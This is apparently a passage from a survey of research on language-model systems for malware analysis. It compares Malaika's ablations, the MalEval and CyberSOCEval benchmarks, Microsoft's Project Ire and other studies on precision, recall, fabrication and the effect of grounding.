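Malaika, the Android system that Qian and colleagues tested on GolfSpy, has the most detailed set of ablations. It mainly runs on DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with downloadable weights, and analyses an app in five steps:

1. Ordinary software extracts the app's code, text strings and manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions. It works out which functions call which others, then selects reachable functions that use sensitive Android features or contain suspicious strings.
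2. A Manifest Analyzer summarises what the app could do and points out risky parts.
3. An Explorer investigates one of the selected functions and proposes a behaviour. It can request a summary of a function, a list of its callers or a summary of the surrounding class (a group of related functions). Once it has found a concrete behaviour, it can search ATT&CK, and the search returns the ten closest techniques.
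4. A Reviewer checks whether the code supports the behaviour and whether the search returned the technique the Explorer named. If not, it sends the finding back with comments.
5. A Summarizer writes the report from the accepted findings. Its instructions forbid it to add new technique numbers.

Qian and colleagues call the division into roles "domain grounding", the program-analysis tools "semantics grounding", and the ATT&CK search "knowledge grounding". A language model writes the function summaries, so a mistake in one could mislead both the Explorer and the Reviewer.

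Up to five Explorer-Reviewer pairs work at once. When the Reviewers have accepted five findings of malicious behaviour, Malaika cancels the remaining work and writes its report. Stopping early saves money but probably lowers recall, because an app may have more than five malicious behaviours.

### The MalEval benchmark

Malaika's developers tested it on MalEval, a benchmark that several of them had helped to build. *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 255 Android apps. Of these, 230 are malicious and belong to 56 families of six types: adware, banking malware, ransomware, rootkits, spyware and other trojans. The other 25 are harmless apps that stand in for false alarms from a malware detector.

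The answers come from 62 reports by security companies. There are fewer reports than samples because a report often describes a whole family. GPT-5 converted the reports into a standard format, and four researchers checked the result and corrected 28 errors. Each piece of evidence consists of an action, an asset and a target, such as "steal", "text messages" and "control server". A model's evidence gets a match score

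S = 0.6 × action + 0.3 × asset + 0.1 × target

where each part is 1 if it matches and 0 if it does not. Evidence counts as correct if S is at least 0.8. A correct action and asset already give 0.9, while no other pair gives more than 0.7, so the target never changes the result. A model that finds the theft of text messages but names the wrong destination gets full credit.

Zheng and colleagues gave seven models short descriptions of an app's functions, including how each function relates to those that call it and those it calls. They then repeated the test without the information about related functions. The table shows the F1 score for evidence and a score for whether the functions a model cited existed in its input, both as percentages.

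| Model | Evidence F1, with related functions | Evidence F1, without | Cited functions exist, with | Cited functions exist, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.0 | 22.5 | 89.3 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.6 | 25.2 | 90.5 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 | 20.2 | 90.9 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.8 | 17.7 | 86.6 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.1 | 17.6 | 77.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.4 | 11.3 | 92.6 | 90.9 |
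| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9 | 5.3 | 69.1 | 53.0 |

This test measures fabrication directly, since any cited function that is not in the input is made up. The extra context reduced fabrication considerably for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama, but by about three points or less for four other models. Qwen3 did slightly worse with it. Every model still cited some nonexistent functions.

Zheng and colleagues also examined 350 reports on 50 malicious apps by hand. Of the wrong reports, 36% had the evidence but chose the wrong type of malware, 34% missed the decisive evidence and 24% failed to connect the evidence they had found. Only 2.6% failed mainly because they went beyond the evidence. Unsupported claims may be more common than this, because they counted each wrong report only under the earliest stage at which it failed. For example, a report that missed the theft of bank details and also invented a behaviour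 was counted only as having missed evidence.

Giving a model more details about an app can improve its verdict without reliably improving its evidence. When the researchers added details such as the app's package name and signature, Gemini 2.5 Pro dismissed 83% of the false alarms, up from 48%. Across the models, the same details had small or inconsistent effects on the evidence scores. A package name may help a model recognise a well-known app without understanding its code.

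On the full benchmark, Malaika scored 46% for identifying the type of malware, compared with 27% for MalEval's own method, in which a model reads the descriptions once and writes a report. Malaika also dismissed 24 of the 25 false alarms. But it misclassified every rootkit, as did every other system in that comparison.

### Removing one part at a time

To test technique mapping, Qian and colleagues chose 20 apps from families with verifiable ATT&CK references. They tested Malaika, its ablations, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They ran each system three times and compared the techniques it reported with the list for the app's family.

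The table shows total mappings across the 20 apps, averaged over the three runs, with the standard deviation between runs. Precision and recall are averages across apps.

| System and model | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Recall | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaika, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75 ± 5 | 37 ± 2 | 67.6% | 24.6% | $0.33 |
| Malaika without separate roles | 44 ± 4 | 22 ± 1 | 66.8% | 18.6% | $0.13 |
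| Malaika without program-analysis tools | 42 ± 6 | 121 ± 13 | 27.9% | 13.2% | $0.12 |
| Malaika without retrieval | 45 ± 1 | 97 ± 7 | 31.7% | 16.0% | $0.19 |
| Malaika without the Reviewer | 78 ± 2 | 40 ± 5 | 65.0% | 25.6% | $0.17 |
| Codex, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46 ± 2 | 171 ± 3 | 19.7% | 14.3% | $0.34 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V3.2 (added instructions) | 41 ± 4 | 209 ± 9 | 15.7% | 12.7% | $0.42 |
| Malaika, GPT-5.4 | 64 ± 5 | 57 ± 12 | 42.1% | 22.8% | $1.67 |
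| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 56 ± 13 | 41 ± 2 | 56.2% | 18.8% | $0.96 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 159 ± 2 | 110 ± 1 | 59.0% | 51.3% | $1.54 |

Program-analysis tools made the largest difference. Without them, the model could still browse the decompiled code, so it had much of the same evidence in a less useful form. But it made more than three times as many wrong mappings and found fewer correct ones. Qian and colleagues report that it relied more on surface signs such as permissions and isolated functions.

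Retrieval was nearly as important for technique mapping. Without it, wrong mappings rose from 37 to 97, but the quality score for the written reports fell only from 56 to 54. The model could still describe many behaviours correctly but give them the wrong ATT&CK label, such as one that was outdated or too strong for the evidence.

Replacing the separate roles with a single agent reduced wrong mappings to 22, but correct mappings also fell, from 75 to 44. Precision hardly changed, so the single agent made fewer errors because it produced fewer mappings. Counting only errors would make this look like an improvement.

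Removing the Reviewer had little effect. Wrong mappings rose from 37 to 40, which is within the spread between runs, and correct ones rose from 75 to 78. Average precision fell by 2.6 percentage points, more than it varied between runs, but all the runs used the same 20 apps, so the difference could disappear with other apps. The Reviewer uses the same model as the Explorer and may share its mistakes, or the other parts may leave few errors for it to catch. Including it nearly doubled the cost.

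The closest thing to a test of grounding as a whole is a comparison between Malaika and two general agents running the same DeepSeek model. Malaika's precision was 68%, while the agents reached 16% and 20%. However, both agents could also read the app's files. They were also designed mainly for their makers' own models, so some of their errors may come from DeepSeek's unfamiliarity with them.

Malaika's answers also changed less from run to run. Qian and colleagues measured the difference between two lists of techniques A and B with the Jaccard distance:

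D = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two runs each report four techniques and share three, they name five different techniques between them, so D = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Malaika's average D was 0.39, compared with 0.83 without program-analysis tools. So even with full grounding, an analyst who ran Malaika twice would usually get two different lists.

### When a general agent does better

Claude Code with Opus 4.7 found 159 correct techniques, more than twice as many as Malaika, but it also made 110 wrong mappings. Which system is more useful depends on the cost of an error. Suppose each correct mapping is worth one point and each wrong one costs c points:

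Claude Code: 159 − 110c

Malaika: 75 − 37c

The scores are equal when c is 84/73, or about 1.15. If the penalty for a wrong mapping is higher than that, Malaika scores higher. An analyst looking for leads may prefer Claude Code, because checking and rejecting a wrong mapping may take only a few minutes. A team that feeds mappings directly into automatic detection rules has more reason to prefer Malaika.

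This comparison does not isolate the effect of grounding, because the models differ and Malaika stops after five accepted findings. Instructions alone did not help Claude Code. When Qian and colleagues gave it instructions for analysing Android malware, it found 157 correct techniques and made 119 wrong mappings.

The case for specialised grounding looks weaker with GPT-5.4. Averaged across apps, Malaika's precision with that model was 42%, compared with 56% for Codex. Pooling the mappings from all the apps narrows the gap to 53% and 58%, so part of it comes from apps with few mappings, which count as much in the average as apps with many. Malaika made 16 more wrong mappings than Codex and eight more correct ones, and cost 74% more per app.

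Qian and colleagues do not explain this result. Their prompts may suit DeepSeek better, or GPT-5.4 may find evidence with less help. They ran the ablations only with DeepSeek, so stronger models may not show the same large gains from program analysis and retrieval.

### Twenty apps and a family-wide answer key

The standard deviations in the table show how much the results vary when a system analyses the same apps again, not how much they would change with other apps. Twenty apps are enough to make a rise from 37 to 121 wrong mappings convincing, but too few to show whether small differences such as the Reviewer's are real. All the apps are for Android, and nobody ran them during the analysis, so the test provides little information about Windows malware or sandbox evidence.

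The answer key adds another uncertainty because it lists techniques for a whole malware family. Besides counting some true claims as false, such a list lowers a system's recall if the sample does not use every listed technique. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the lists as a substitute for sample-by-sample answers, which would require experts to reverse-engineer every app.

Faults in the answer key could change the choice between Malaika and Claude Code. In the GolfSpy case, a third of each system's mappings that were marked wrong were marked that way because of faults in the key. If that were true of all 20 apps, Malaika's pooled precision would be about 78% and Claude Code's about 73%. Malaika would then be the better choice only if an error did about 2.2 times as much harm as a correct mapping did good. One app is a weak basis for such a correction, but the calculation shows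 how much the result depends on the key.

The stronger models may also have benefited from memorizing ATT&CK's lists, which are public. Qian and colleagues did not test what the models could answer from the family name alone.

The gains from grounding also depend on the task. Xuan and colleagues' TTPDetect clearly beat the same model given only decompiled code. In CTIConnect, retrieval helped far more with linking catalogue entries than with identifying techniques in threat reports.

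### Scores without an ungrounded comparison

Many published scores measure how well a model does with evidence but not how much the evidence helped. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, includes 609 multiple-choice questions about malware. The researchers ran Windows malware in CrowdStrike's sandbox, had a language model write questions about the resulting reports, and then had experts check and edit every question. The model being tested receives the report and must select all the correct options and no others.

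The models answered 23% to 34% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would score about 0.6%, or 4.3% if the guesser always chose exactly one option. A model that picks two of three correct options gets no credit, so these scores don't mean that two thirds or more of the models' individual claims were wrong.

Deason and colleagues did not test the models without the sandbox reports, and some questions may not need them. A model could use general knowledge to answer one question in the paper's shortened example, about which Windows function best indicates process injection. Cutting the reports down to selected fields hardly affected the scores, which the researchers take as evidence that models can pick out the relevant data. But those fields included the malware's family name, the sandbox's verdict and its ATT&CK labels, so a model could have copied some answers without interpreting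 the recorded activity.

Cyber Security News reported that the scores originally ranged from 15% to 28%. After publication, Microsoft found a bug in the benchmark's code, and the corrected range was six to eight points higher.

Later work on the malware questions is scarce. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) used the benchmark's questions about threat reports but skipped those about malware. The sandbox reports for the malware questions took up about 32,000 tokens even when shortened, four times the longest text its models were trained on. Deason and colleagues finished their tests before GPT-5 and Claude 4 came out.

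Microsoft's Project Ire detected a much smaller share of the malware in a test on hard files than in one on Windows drivers. The driver test may have been easier partly because its malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use, so the models' training data could have included information about some of them. This was less likely in the test on hard files, which were all newer than the models' training data. In both tests, the published rates imply that slightly more than half of the files were malicious, a far higher share than most companies would see.

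Microsoft did not report how the same models perform without the decompilers, or how many false claims its checking tool removes. The project's web page, *Project Ire*, still gives only the driver results. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a 2026 case in which Project Ire avoided two likely errors. The file, a program that gives outsiders control of a computer, contained a function whose name suggested that it handled a network driver. The function actually wrote a Run key. Project Ire found the name suspicious but did not claim that the program intercepted network traffic. The file also contained the text "BelievemeIamMustang-Panda", which includes the name of a known group, but Project Ire did not name an actor.

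Microsoft's researchers searched for a sample that behaved like the LOTUSLITE family, and they identified the family themselves after reading Project Ire's report. This single run on a selected sample shows that the system can limit its claims to what the evidence supports, but it doesn't show how often the system does so.

In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) gave models decompiled code from Ghidra and asked only whether each program was malicious. On older files, Llama 3.3 70B detected 85% of the malware but also flagged 260 of 330 harmless programs. On 148 files from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 95% and a recall of 59%. Flagging every file would already have given a precision of 81%, because 120 of the 148 were malicious.

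Fine-tuning raised Gemini's recall to 84%, and Chawla and Prasad conclude that the tuned model beat a conventional classifier. But their tables are inconsistent about how many of the 28 harmless files the classifier wrongly flagged. One lists 4, while the classifier's accuracy and precision in the other fit 24. If 4 is correct, the classifier beat the tuned model. The study also didn't include a test without decompiled code.

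Two reviews suggest that such gaps are common. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* found only two papers on malware analysis and detection, and calls this the least developed area in its collection. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, from July 2026, covers 74 studies of systems that investigate public sources. More than 20 of them name hallucination as a concern, but the only rate measured for a complete system is the 4% rate for a system with a private collection. Other researchers can't repeat that test. The reviewers selected the studies partly by hand and may have missed other measurements.

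The July review also warns about multiple-choice tests. It cites one in which GPT-4o answered 91% of general security questions correctly, while human experts averaged 72%. It also cites a test that followed the steps of real threat analysis, in which no model produced acceptable reports on complex attackers.

### Newer models

Models have improved since most of these tests. MalwareTips' *Nuclear-Sabotage Malware Benchmark Trips Up Most Frontier AI Models* describes a 2026 test in which SentinelLabs, SentinelOne's research group, had models investigate Fast16, sabotage malware older than Stuxnet. The investigation had eight stages, and new evidence repeatedly contradicted a model's earlier conclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages three times, with different reasoning settings. GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 analysed parts of the malware well but did not finish.

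Grounding works only if a model can abandon a refuted conclusion, so the result suggests real progress. But the test covered a single piece of malware, and a model can complete the stages and still make false claims. The test also left out Anthropic's Mythos 5, which still required special clearance at the time, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*. In the table below, no comparison of results with and without grounding includes GPT-5.6 Sol or a newer model.

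| Study | Comparison | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Malaika without and with program-analysis tools | Wrong mappings fell from 121 to 37, correct ones rose from 42 to 75 | 20 apps, family-wide answer key |
| Qian and colleagues | Malaika without and with retrieval | Wrong mappings fell from 97 to 37, correct ones rose from 45 to 75 | Same apps and key, ablation on one model only |
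| Qian and colleagues | Malaika without and with the Reviewer | Wrong mappings fell from 40 to 37, correct ones from 78 to 75 | Too few apps to detect a small effect |
| Qian and colleagues | Codex and Malaika, both with GPT-5.4 | Precision was 56% for Codex and 42% for Malaika | The systems differ in many ways |
| Zheng and colleagues | Seven models without and with related functions | Evidence F1 rose by 1 to 8 points | Older models, reports often describe whole families |
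| Xuan and colleagues | Decompiled code only and full TTPDetect | Precision rose from 72% to 93%, recall from 69% to 94% | 14 techniques, code compiled for the test |
| CTIConnect | Memory and fitted retrieval | Large gain for catalogue links, small gain for techniques in reports | No malware samples |
| Deason and colleagues | None, sandbox report always supplied | 23% to 34% of questions fully correct | Some questions may not need the report |
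| Microsoft | None, tools always available | Precision 0.89 and recall 0.26 on hard files | Scores verdicts, not the claims behind them |
| Chawla and Prasad | None, decompiled code always supplied | Precision 95% and recall 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2025 files | 28 harmless files, inconsistent tables |
| *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* | None, review of 74 studies | One measured hallucination rate, 4% | Private collection, favourable conditions |
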